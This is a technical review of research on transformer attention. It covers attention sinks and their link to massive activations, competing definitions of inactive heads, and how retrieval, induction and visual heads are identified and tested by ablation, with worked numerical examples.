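The theorem is about a specific task. The input is a sequence of at least four token vectors. The first is a fixed start token with no content, and all the others carry random content. One of them, at a random position j, is marked as the trigger. The model must output

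y_j = (x_2 + x_3 + … + x_j) / (j − 1)

at the trigger, which is the mean of the tokens so far without the start token, and the zero vector at every other position. Its error is the worst error at any position on any input.

For a single attention layer with one head, given any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with an error of at most η places at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start token at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

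The proof relies on softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even where the output must be zero. If a fixed share of the weight at a non-trigger position went to ordinary tokens, the model would have to shrink their value vectors to almost zero. But computing the mean at the trigger requires those value vectors. Ran-Milo considers two three-token inputs that end in the same trigger and differ only in the content of the middle token. If the middle token's value vector has been shrunk in both, the two outputs can differ noticeably only along the trigger's value vector. The correct answers differ by half the difference between the middle tokens, and Ran-Milo chooses tokens for which this difference points partly in another direction, so the model gets at least one answer wrong. The start token has no content to preserve, so the model can attend to it and output zero.

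For models with several layers, the conclusion is much weaker. If the trigger is at position 3 or later, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one layer has a position, other than the start and the trigger, that gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the start token. The layer and position may differ between inputs. The proof covers stacks of single-head attention layers without MLPs. Ran-Milo also trained a four-layer model with four heads per layer, which solved the task with low error. One head in its last layer gave the start token almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks.

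A network could satisfy the theorem's conclusion and still score 0% on the usual measure. Suppose that on a 64-token text, a head gives the first token all its attention at one later position and none at the others. Including the first token's attention to itself, the head's average attention to the first token is 2/64, or about 0.03, far below the cut-off of 0.3. Sun and colleagues trained models with few sinks, but even these had more sinks than the theorem would require. In one model, 1.2% of 1,024 heads had a sink, or about 12 heads, and in another, with very small heads, 4.1% did.

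Those models were also trained to predict text, not to solve Ran-Milo's task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It would be relevant if a language model had to do something similar, such as gathering information when an apostrophe appears and otherwise adding nothing. A head in Gemma 7B seems to work this way. But the theorem requires a very small worst-case error and doesn't specify how small, so we can't use it to predict how many sinks a real model should have.

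Ran-Milo also proves that attention can solve the task exactly, with no weight on the start token, if ReLU replaces softmax. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so all the weights can be zero at once. For this task, then, the sink is necessary because softmax weights must sum to one.

### Sinks and massive activations

Massive activations are hidden-state values hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, found in a few channels of a few tokens. Some researchers use them to identify sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations cause the sinks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also treat sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which they trace to a single layer in each model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of how current models are designed and trained, and that each can occur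 without the other.

The layer-by-layer evidence for a link is moderate. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 ± 0.25 across models between changes in the size of the first token's hidden state and changes in the share of sink heads. They note that Llama-3-8B artificially lowers the figure because that hidden state is already very large in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate.

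A correlation of this kind can also miss a causal link that takes effect one layer later. Suppose the first token's size in a ten-layer model jumps once, at layer 3, and the sinks it causes all appear at layer 4. The correlation between the two sets of changes is then −0.11. Some delay is likely because attention runs before the MLP within each layer, and an MLP usually produces the massive activation. A high correlation could also arise without a causal link if both changes happened at the same depth for separate reasons.

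Evidence on whether massive activations appear before attention sinks is mixed. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) dated each by the layer with its largest jump. Massive activations came two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia-410m and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B. In the Qwen3 data from *Before Attention Sinks Form*, massive activations appeared at layer 6 on every prompt, but the sink appeared at layer 3 on 10 prompts and at layer 7 on the other 40. The mean sink onset of 6.2 would have hidden the 10 prompts where the sink came first. This result depends on counting activations as massive only when the largest value was thousands of times the median. With lower cut-offs, moderately large values appeared in earlier layers, so a milder version of the same process might still have come before the sink.

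Shi and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3-4B, where a sink was already visible in the layer that produced the massive activation. That layer's MLP could not have caused the sink, because the layer's attention had already run. They propose that the first token's hidden state had already settled into a fixed direction, which the MLP then amplified. If so, the hidden state's direction may matter more to the sink than its size.

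Interventions on trained models show that the dependence varies between models. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at the first token of Llama-3-8B, the share of sink heads fell from 85–100% to zero. Li held the three largest channels at zero or at their median throughout the network. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose in Pythia-410m (0.640 to 0.713). Li used only eight texts, and the edit made all three models much worse at prediction. Still, the effect in Llama-3-8B was selective, since attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, and the sinks in the other two models remained despite the damage to prediction.

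Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that their own ablation had similar effects in other models. The two methods are not equivalent, because removing an MLP's output takes away everything it added to the first token, including any change of direction, not only three large values.

Sun and colleagues asked whether a model could develop one phenomenon without the other. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

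| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
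| Training loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activation but left the attention sinks in place. Training only on long contexts reduced the sinks instead. In one case, the share of sink heads fell to 13% while the largest activation grew tenfold.

The findings on massive activations and on sinks both depend on how the outcome is measured. One rule counts a value as massive if it is above 100 and above 1,000 times the median. By that rule, a maximum of 92 fails, but 153 and 520 might pass, depending on the median. Sun and colleagues measured all sinks on 64-token texts, so for the long-context models they measured attention at positions where the training loss had never applied. This may partly explain the low percentages. The normalisation results don't have that problem, and they are the stronger evidence that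 sinks can occur without massive activations.

These results are compatible with the large values causing sinks in ordinary models. Standard normalisation rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before attention. If a few channels are thousands of times larger than the rest, they dominate the rescaled vector, making it nearly the same whatever the token was. Its key is then nearly constant too, and heads can learn to attend to it. Sun and colleagues describe this mechanism in Llama and Qwen models, and it fits the ablations in Llama-3-8B. Their retrained models show that a sink can also form in another way, without the large values.

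Much of the dispute therefore comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that sinks and massive activations usually occur together, which both sides accept. The second is that sinks depend on massive activations, which is well supported for Llama-3-8B, doubtful for GPT-2 and contested for Pythia-410m. The third is that a transformer can't have sinks without massive activations, which is false because the retrained models do.

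One real disagreement remains about what causes sinks. Shi and colleagues attribute them to massive activations rather than to softmax, but in Ran-Milo's results softmax is the deciding factor, at least on one task. In Ran-Milo's single-layer experiments, no entry of any input vector was larger than 1, so the attention layer's input contained no massive activations. The softmax models still gave the first token nearly all their attention at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU models gave it almost none.

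## Inactive heads, defined by attention or by output

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. The first-token test counts a head as inactive if it has a strong attention sink, which is justified only if the first token's value vector is close to zero.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) defines a head as dormant when it gives most of its weight to the first token, adds very little to the residual stream and has little effect on the model's output. The label applies to each token separately, so a head can be dormant at one token and active at the next. Researchers can measure the three parts of this definition separately, and the results may disagree.

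### When a sink head is silent

Take a text of two tokens and a head whose value vectors have a single entry each. At the second position, the head gives weight a to the first token and 1 − a to the second, and its output is

o = a·v₁ + (1 − a)·v₂

| Head | Weight a on first token | v₁ | v₂ | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
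| D | 0.2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Heads A and B have the same attention pattern, but B's output is 19 times as large. Head C has no first-token sink, but it outputs as little as A because both its values are small. Head D outputs nothing because its two contributions cancel.

A head can still be active when the first token's value vector is exactly zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that if v₁ = 0 and the attention weight on the first token is a, the head's output is (1 − a) times what it would be if the head ignored that token. A weight of 0.9 leaves 10% of that output, but a weight of 0.3, the usual cut-off for a sink, leaves 70%.

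Reasoning in the other direction, from a silent head to a small value vector, works only for strong sinks. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output is no longer than δ, and none of its value vectors is longer than V. The other tokens can then cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution, so, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove, the sink's value vector v_s satisfies

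‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With V = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.17. When ε is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least V, so it rules nothing out.

In language models the premise seems to hold for strong sinks. Guo and colleagues argue that training creates a feedback loop, in which softmax moves attention towards tokens with small value vectors and heavy attention then shrinks those vectors further. Fu and colleagues tested the premise by setting the first token's value vector to zero. In Qwen3-8B, doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention left MMLU accuracy unchanged at about 75%. Doing it in every head cut accuracy to 50%, so the vector evidently matters in some heads with weaker sinks. They describe the loss from editing every head as negligible, which is more accurate for Qwen3-14B, where accuracy fell from 79% to 75%.

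Image models have strong sinks of both kinds. In the vision model DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and another with value vectors of normal length that sent nearly the same update to every position. When they intervened on vision models, zeroing the value vectors of the first kind made little difference, but removing the contribution of the second kind changed the model's final representations. Every token in these models can attend to every other, so the results don't show how common the second kind is in language models. However, the image sinks in Gemma-4 also have value vectors of normal length, which suggests that the second kind occurs outside vision models too.

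### Six scores and their normalised versions

The twelve scores that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared are six basic scores and a normalised version of each. The basic scores mostly give conflicting results for heads A to D. The last column below assumes cut-offs of 0.9 for the weight, 0.2 for the entropy (a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention) and 0.1 for the lengths.

| Score | Sign of inactivity | Heads flagged |
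|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High | A, B |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low | A, B, C |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Near zero | A, C |
| Average length of the value vectors | Near zero | C |
| Length of the output at the last token | Near zero | A, C, D |
| Average length of the output | Near zero | A, C |

Head D counts as inactive at the last token but not on average, because at the first token it can attend only to that token and outputs 4.

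The normalised versions divide a head's score by the mean score of all the heads in its layer. One cut-off can then be used for layers whose outputs differ in scale, but whether a head counts as inactive also depends on the other heads in its layer. Suppose the four heads of one layer have average output lengths of 0.1 each, and those of another have 1, 1, 1 and 9. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.457 in one test. With that cut-off, no head in the first layer is inactive, because each scores 1. In the second layer the mean is 3, so three heads score 0.33 and count as inactive, although their outputs are ten times as long as those in the first layer.

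Weights, entropies and lengths have no common scale, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds at quantiles of each score. The scores then flag comparable numbers of heads, but the thresholds can be far from what "inactive" suggests. In the test on an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model where the threshold for normalised output was 0.457, the threshold for first-token weight was 0.077. A head at that threshold gives over 90% of its attention to other tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens would also count as inactive on any text of up to 60 tokens.

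Researchers also have to choose where to measure a head's output. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it before the output matrix, then repeated the test after the matrix on three models. The average share of heads they could remove barely changed, from 8.6% before the matrix to 8.3% after it. The share changed more in individual models, rising from 7.5% to 9.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and falling from 7.3% to 6.0% in Qwen2.5-3B.

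### How many heads each score finds

The overlap of 0.58 between the two closest scores can be converted into the fraction of heads they share. If two sets of k heads share m, the overlap J is m / (2k − m), so the shared fraction is

m / k = 2J / (1 + J) = 1.16 / 1.58 ≈ 0.73

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report a maximum precision of 0.73, where precision is the fraction of heads flagged by one score that another score also flags. For sets of equal size, this restates the same result. Each score flags about 10% of heads, so random choice would give a precision of about 0.10. The closest pair of scores therefore clearly measures something in common.

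In the main experiment, the researchers scored every head afresh for each MMLU question, set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero and recorded the model's answer. On average across 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they could remove 12.18% of a model's heads with the best of the eleven other scores and 4.61% with the first-token test while keeping accuracy within 1%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 125 and 47 heads. The claim that the first-token test misses more than 7% of heads refers to the gap of 7.57 percentage points, which is 62% of the heads that the best score can remove. This gap is a difference between two counts, so it doesn't show that the larger set contains every head in the smaller one.

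Choosing the best of eleven scores for each model, on the same benchmark used to report the result, biases the comparison towards the alternatives. But a single alternative, the normalised average output, still did better than the first-token test in the three models used for the output-matrix test, removing 8.6% of heads compared with 2.6%. It was also the best score overall on MMLU by area under the curve.

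However, it ranked first in only 5 of the 14 models on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, while the first-token test ranked first in 3. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the counts were 7 and 2. The average share of removable heads under the first-token test was 10.0% on PIQA and 6.9% on WinoGrande, compared with 21.4% and 14.5% for the best alternative. Individual figures can be erratic. On PIQA, the first-token test removed no heads from Llama-3.1-8B but 31.3% from its instruction-tuned version. The 1% limit may be partly responsible, because a small early dip in accuracy can end the count.

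Some of the misses occur because the sink is not always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2-7B splits its attention between the first token and a later one. Other models don't need a sink token. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and Fu and colleagues found low gate values in many of its heads even though it has no first-token sink.

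The first-token score can still be useful for choosing heads to remove. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, used it to select a fixed set of heads for each model. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. The score did better than two common pruning criteria, one based on the size of the weights and the other, Wanda-SP, based on both weights and activations. Sok and colleagues did not compare the score with the length of the head's output, so their result is compatible with that of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

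### What zeroing tests

Zeroing a head whose output is already close to zero changes little by construction. The test therefore favours scores based on output length. Mean ablation would ask whether the head adds anything that varies with the input. If o is a head's output and ō its average over the dataset, then

average of ‖o‖² = ‖ō‖² + average of ‖o − ō‖²

The left side is the average squared change from zeroing, and the last term is the average squared change from mean ablation. The two differ by the squared length of the average output. If one head always outputs 3 and another outputs 1 or −1 equally often, zeroing changes the first head's output more, while mean ablation changes only the second's. A head with a very short output counts as inactive under both tests, judging only by the size of the change.

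The choice between zeroing and mean ablation matters particularly for first-token sinks. In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker, the marker's value vector in a given head never changes. A head that gives the marker all its attention therefore always outputs the same vector. If that vector is long, the head counts as active under zeroing but inactive under mean ablation. The first-token test might therefore perform better if mean ablation were the standard.

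Direct measurements suggest that replacing head outputs with zeros and replacing them with their means often do similar damage overall. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced single entries of head outputs and found that most were distributed around zero, though a minority were not. Replacing a random half of the entries in Mistral 7B reduced next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros and 49.7% with means. With values taken from random or generated text, accuracy fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. But random selection averages over the unusual entries, so the similar totals for zeros and means don't show that the two methods would rank individual heads the same way.

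### Inactive on which input, and for which task

The 12% is the share of heads that can be removed on a typical question, not a fixed set of idle heads. In an earlier version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used normalised average output to classify heads as "dormant", and counted how often each head was dormant across 14,042 MMLU questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46 of the 1,024 heads were dormant on at least 95% of questions, but none were dormant on all of them. Qwen2.5-14B had 12 heads that were dormant on every question.

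The number of dormant heads also depends on the kind of text. On 10,000 educational web texts, each cut to 500 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B had more dormant heads on prose and fewer on code, citations and lists. The share of alphabetic characters alone explained 29.5% of the variance. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues zeroed the Llama 2-7B head that has a sink on Wikipedia text but not on code, the model's predictions became much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia.

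MMLU measures only a small part of what a head does, because the answer is one letter, read from the model's prediction at the last position. In the final layer, a head's output at earlier positions can't affect that letter, so zeroing it there wouldn't change the benchmark score, even if the head were essential for predicting all the other words in the text. In earlier layers, a head's output at other positions affects the answer only if later heads carry its effects to the last position.

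Pruning can reduce accuracy much more on tasks that require a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. When Sok and colleagues pruned 12.5% of the attention heads in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.0% on MMLU, but from 86.1% to 31.7% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They had chosen the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, so some may have been active on maths problems. Errors can also build up over a long answer. Gemma-3-12B, however, kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy.

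Zeroing heads reduced accuracy less on the same benchmark when the heads were chosen separately for each input. Selecting heads by normalised output, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero between 16.0% and 26.8% of heads in three models while keeping GSM8K accuracy within 1% of the original. With the first-token test, they could zero 16.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies. When Sok and colleagues pruned it at 12.5%, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.1% to 44.5%, a far smaller loss than in Qwen3-4B. The contrast between the two studies therefore depends partly on which models they used.

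The choice of outcome can reverse the ranking of two definitions. In Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25%, Sok and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.6 after removing the heads with the strongest first-token sinks, and 10.8 after pruning with Wanda-SP. Judged by perplexity, Wanda-SP was much better at finding dispensable parts. But average accuracy on the eight multiple-choice benchmarks was higher with the first-token score (63.1%) than with Wanda-SP (57.2%).

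## Heads named for what they do

Researchers call some heads inactive because they seem to have no effect, and name others for the job they do. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, a retrieval head copies a fact out of a long document, and a visual head reads a particular part of an image. Researchers mostly choose these names by scoring where a head attends while the model performs a task. But a head can attend to the right place without influencing the answer, so the name also needs support from an experiment that changes what the head does.

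### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, complete repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to write B next. Researchers usually score a head on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself, averaging the attention that each token in the copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. This score measures only where the head attends, so a researcher has to look at the head's output to check whether it makes B more likely. Huang's ablations on a similar copying task in GPT-2 small did not show whether the important heads did any copying.

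Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, defined retrieval heads with a test called needle in a haystack. They hide a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if, when the model writes that token, the head gives more attention to the same token in the needle than to anything else in the input. The retrieval score is

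score = needle tokens the head copied / tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "under the old stone bridge", with five tokens, and the model repeats it correctly. One head's attention might look like this:

| Token being written | Weight on that token in the needle | Largest weight elsewhere | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| under | 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |
| the | 0.30 | 0.45 | No |
| old | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
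| stone | 0.40 | 0.41 | No |
| bridge | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes |

The head copied three of the five tokens, so its score is 0.6. Only the largest weight counts, so the head narrowly missed "stone" with a weight of 0.40 but got credit for "old" with a weight of 0.10. Its average weight on the correct token was 0.38. Another head could give the correct token 0.38 every time and the first token of the text 0.40, and it would have the same average but a retrieval score of 0. A strong attention sink can therefore hide a head that consistently attends to the needle.

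### A threshold of 0.1 or 0.01

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths and ten needle positions. They averaged each head's score over the tests and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads passed. Another 25% to 52% scored above zero but below 0.1, and the rest never copied anything.

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) use a threshold of 0.01 and attribute it to Wu and colleagues, whose paper gives 0.1. The two thresholds are equivalent in a single test with a five-token needle, because a head that copies any of the tokens scores at least 0.2. But when scores are averaged over 600 such tests, a head must copy 300 of the 3,000 tokens to reach 0.1 and only 30 to reach 0.01, for example by copying one token in every twentieth test.

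With the lower threshold, retrieval heads are no longer rare. Patel and colleagues ran the test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. They counted 203 retrieval heads among the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B (26%), 183 among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B (18%) and 212 among the 1,024 in Phi-3.5 (21%). These totals include heads that passed in just one language. Counting only the heads that passed in all five lowers the shares to 15%, 8% and 9%, which is still more than the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found in other models with the stricter threshold and English alone.

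The threshold also affects how multilingual the heads appear. Patel and colleagues report that the five languages share 57.6% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. A head that scores 0.012 in four languages and 0.009 in the fifth doesn't count as shared, although its behaviour hardly differs across the five languages.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token, because a head that copies a little in every test can have the same average as one that copies a lot in a few. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts.

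The heads with the highest scores matter for the task. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100, whereas masking random heads did much less damage. The models typically began to give incomplete answers once the heads scoring above 0.4 were masked, and they invented answers more often as more heads were masked. Because the decline was gradual, it gives no particular reason to set the boundary at 0.1.

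### A comparison that survives a change of detector

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, asked whether rotary position embeddings interfere with retrieval. Llama and Mistral models use these embeddings to encode position by rotating queries and keys. Different entries of a query rotate at different speeds, and a setting called the base controls the speed of the slowest rotations. Developers raise the base to help models handle long texts. One hypothesis was that a higher base would leave a model with fewer retrieval heads.

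Bayram scored heads more simply than Wu and colleagues, by the share of tests in which a head's largest attention weight at the answer position falls anywhere on the needle. The threshold was again 0.1. The table gives the number of retrieval heads in three runs that differed only in random seed, and a comparison explained below.

| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads in three runs | Difference in query weights |
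|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 42, 36, 33 | +0.47 (not significant) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47, 49, 50 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87, 81, 85 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59, 58, 63 | −0.49 |

The model with the lowest base had the fewest retrieval heads, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. But two models with the same base differed by more than 30 heads, so the base can't be the main influence on the count. The counts also changed with the texts and the threshold. In other runs, with different context lengths, OLMo-2 had 95 retrieval heads and Qwen2.5 had 62. In checkpoints from OLMo-2's training, the count stayed near 100 for about 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449, far above the figures for the released model. Later training or different detection settings might explain the gap, and either way the two sets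 of counts are not comparable.

The last column compares retrieval heads with all other heads in the same model. Bayram measured the size of the weights that produce each entry of a head's query, as a rough guide to how much the head uses that entry. Each value in the column is the difference between the two groups' means, divided by the standard deviation. Retrieval heads had larger query weights than other heads in OLMo-2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5.

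To test whether these differences could be due to chance, Bayram shuffled the retrieval labels among the heads within each layer. Shuffling within layers matters because heads in the same layer resemble each other, and retrieval heads tend to cluster in certain layers. For LLaMA-2, an ordinary test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave p = 0.000007. The shuffling test gave p = 0.43, so randomly chosen heads from the same layers often showed a difference at least as large.

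Bayram then repeated the comparison with a stricter detector that measures attention from the answer's own tokens back to the needle. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 in OLMo-2. The lists of retrieval heads had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 in OLMo-2 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5, so they shared about 64% and 36% of their heads, respectively. Yet the difference in query weights remained positive in OLMo-2 (+0.28 with the original detector and +0.45 with the stricter one, in a smaller sample) and negative in Qwen2.5 (−0.58 and −0.62). The signs also held in both models at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.3.

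The contrast between OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 is therefore more stable than the number or identity of the selected heads, because it holds as long as the heads selected by either detector differ from the rest in the same direction. The size of the difference is less stable, ranging from 0.22 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 across thresholds. Both detectors also measure attention to a needle in the same artificial task, so the result might not extend to a definition based on ordinary documents or on a head's output.

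In Bayram's main intervention, the direction of the effect was again consistent, but its size depended on how many heads Bayram edited. Setting the slowest-rotating entries to zero in the retrieval heads lowered accuracy on the needle test in all five models tried. In Mistral-7B, editing the top 30 of 97 heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, the top 60 by 22.5 points and all 97 by 69 points. A researcher who edited only the top 30 would have concluded that the intervention barely affected Mistral-7B.

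The results also depended on which detector identified the retrieval heads. When Bayram edited half of these heads in Mistral, accuracy fell by 20.5 points with the original detector and by 100 points with the stricter one. Editing control heads from the same layers also did serious damage with the original detector, but none with the stricter one. This suggests that the original detector had missed important retrieval heads, leaving them among the controls.

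### Retrieval in different tasks

Copying is a narrow kind of retrieval, because a model can also use a passage without repeating its words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads without using the answer. They gave the model a set of documents followed by a question. For each head, they added up the attention weight from each question token to the relevant documents, then averaged these totals over the question's tokens.

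In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by this score included only 8 of the top 32 copying heads. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had used the needle test itself to find the copying heads, and 70 examples from a question-answering benchmark to find the query-focused heads. Evidently, the heads that best match a description of a behaviour are not always the ones the behaviour most depends on.

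Patel and colleagues changed the task differently, putting the needle in English and having the model answer in another language, so that a head could not score by matching identical tokens. A second language model identified the needle tokens corresponding to each answer token. Patel and colleagues call the heads found this way retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, these were most common in the middle layers, while 18 of the top 50 ordinary retrieval heads were in the last three layers.

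Masking the top 25 retrieval-transition heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 for ordinary retrieval heads. The benchmarks used one language at a time, so retrieval-transition heads matter even when the model has nothing to translate. On the Chinese version of one benchmark, however, masking ordinary retrieval heads lowered accuracy more, by 10.7 points compared with 6.7.

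How much two rankings of heads appear to overlap depends on how far down a researcher looks. For English in Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary retrieval and retrieval-transition heads shared 2 of the top 15, 10 of the top 25, 26 of the top 50 and 63 of the top 100. In Llama, the copying and query-focused rankings shared a quarter of their top 32 heads but half of their top 64. Longer lists share more heads by chance, but in Qwen2.5-7B chance would account for only about 13 of the 63 heads shared in the top 100. The rankings seem to overlap fairly well across a broad group of heads but differ in which of those heads they place at the top.

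Heavy attention to the right document can also be misleading if the head attends to everything. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, score each head by comparing the relevant document with distractors:

S = e^(s⁺/t) / (e^(s⁺/t) + sum of e^(s⁻/t) over the distractors)

Here s⁺ is the attention from the question to the relevant document, s⁻ is the attention from the question to a distractor, and t controls how sharply the score separates them. Suppose one head gives the relevant document 0.50 and a single distractor 0.45, while another gives them 0.20 and 0.01. The query-focused score ranks the first head higher, but the contrastive score with t = 0.1 ranks the second higher, at 0.87 to 0.62.

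Tran and colleagues used the top eight heads to rank search results, and the choice of heads depended little on the data. When they replaced general questions with biomedical, scientific, financial or fact-checking texts, six or seven of the eight heads stayed the same. Two independent samples of 1,000 questions shared 7.3 of the eight heads on average. The eighth and ninth heads had nearly equal scores, so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary, but swapping them hardly changed the search rankings.

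Changing the formula could matter far more. Tran and colleagues tried dividing attention to the relevant document by attention to the distractors. On a scale from 0 to 100, average ranking quality in Mistral-7B was 50.6 with this ratio and 50.9 with the contrastive score, but in Qwen3-4B it was 18.0 with the ratio and 52.4 with the contrastive score. A head that gives almost no attention to any document can have a very large ratio because the denominator is close to zero. All of these formulas reward attention to relevant documents over distractors, so a verbal description of the method would not distinguish them.

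### Twelve definitions of a visual head

In these comparisons the score and the task usually changed together. Kadir and Sonntag varied these choices one at a time in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (October 2026). They studied heads in vision-language models that attend to the part of an image a question asks about. Two methods published in 2026 had found such heads under the names "gaze heads" and "visual retrieval heads", using different questions, images and token positions.

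Kadir and Sonntag showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures and measured how much attention each head paid to the picture in question. They combined three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Query type | Ordinal (what is happening in the picture at a given position) or referring (find a named object) |
| Attention source | The last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer |
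| Image collection | Comic panels or photographs |

This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives twelve definitions. For each one, Kadir and Sonntag averaged the attention over examples and took the 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of the model's total. They also split the images at random and applied each definition to both halves, to see how much the list changed through sampling alone.

| What changed | Heads shared among the top 100 (median) | Range |
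|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the sample of images | – | 96–99 |
| Image collection | 84 | 78–91 |
| Query type | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

The lists are therefore highly reproducible under a fixed definition, but changing where the attention is read replaces about half the heads. Finding the same heads in a second sample is good evidence against sampling noise, but it doesn't test whether a different definition would change the list.

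The effect of one choice also depends on the others. When the query type changed, 35 to 37 heads stayed on the list if the attention came from the last token, compared with 73 to 79 if it came from the question's tokens. Lists based on the question's tokens and the answer's tokens shared 70 to 79 heads, but each shared only 36 to 51 with the list based on the last token. Much of the instability comes from definitions that use the last token, and the medians for query type and attention source do not show this.

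List length matters here too. The two published methods shared 2 of their top 20 heads in this model when each used its own kind of images, and 38 of their top 100 when both used comics. In seven other models, they shared between 25 and 86 of the top 100. These raw counts are hard to compare across models because a random set of 100 heads could share between 3 and 76 with the gaze heads.

Two rankings of heads can agree well overall but disagree near the top. With referring queries and attention from the question's tokens, the highest-ranked head was the same for comics and photographs. The overlap then fell to about a third for lists of three to eight heads, and settled at 80% to 85% from about 40 heads onwards. A paper comparing these two rankings would therefore report low agreement if it used the top five heads and high agreement if it used the top 100.

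### Steering and masking

Kadir and Sonntag tested all twelve sets with two interventions. Steering forces the chosen heads to attend to one part of an image, which tests whether redirecting them can change the answer (steerability). Masking stops the heads from attending to the image at all, which tests whether the model needs them to read it (necessity). A set can have either property without the other. Steering heads that the model doesn't normally use might still change its answer, and redirecting heads that it does need might have little effect on the answer because other heads carry the same information.

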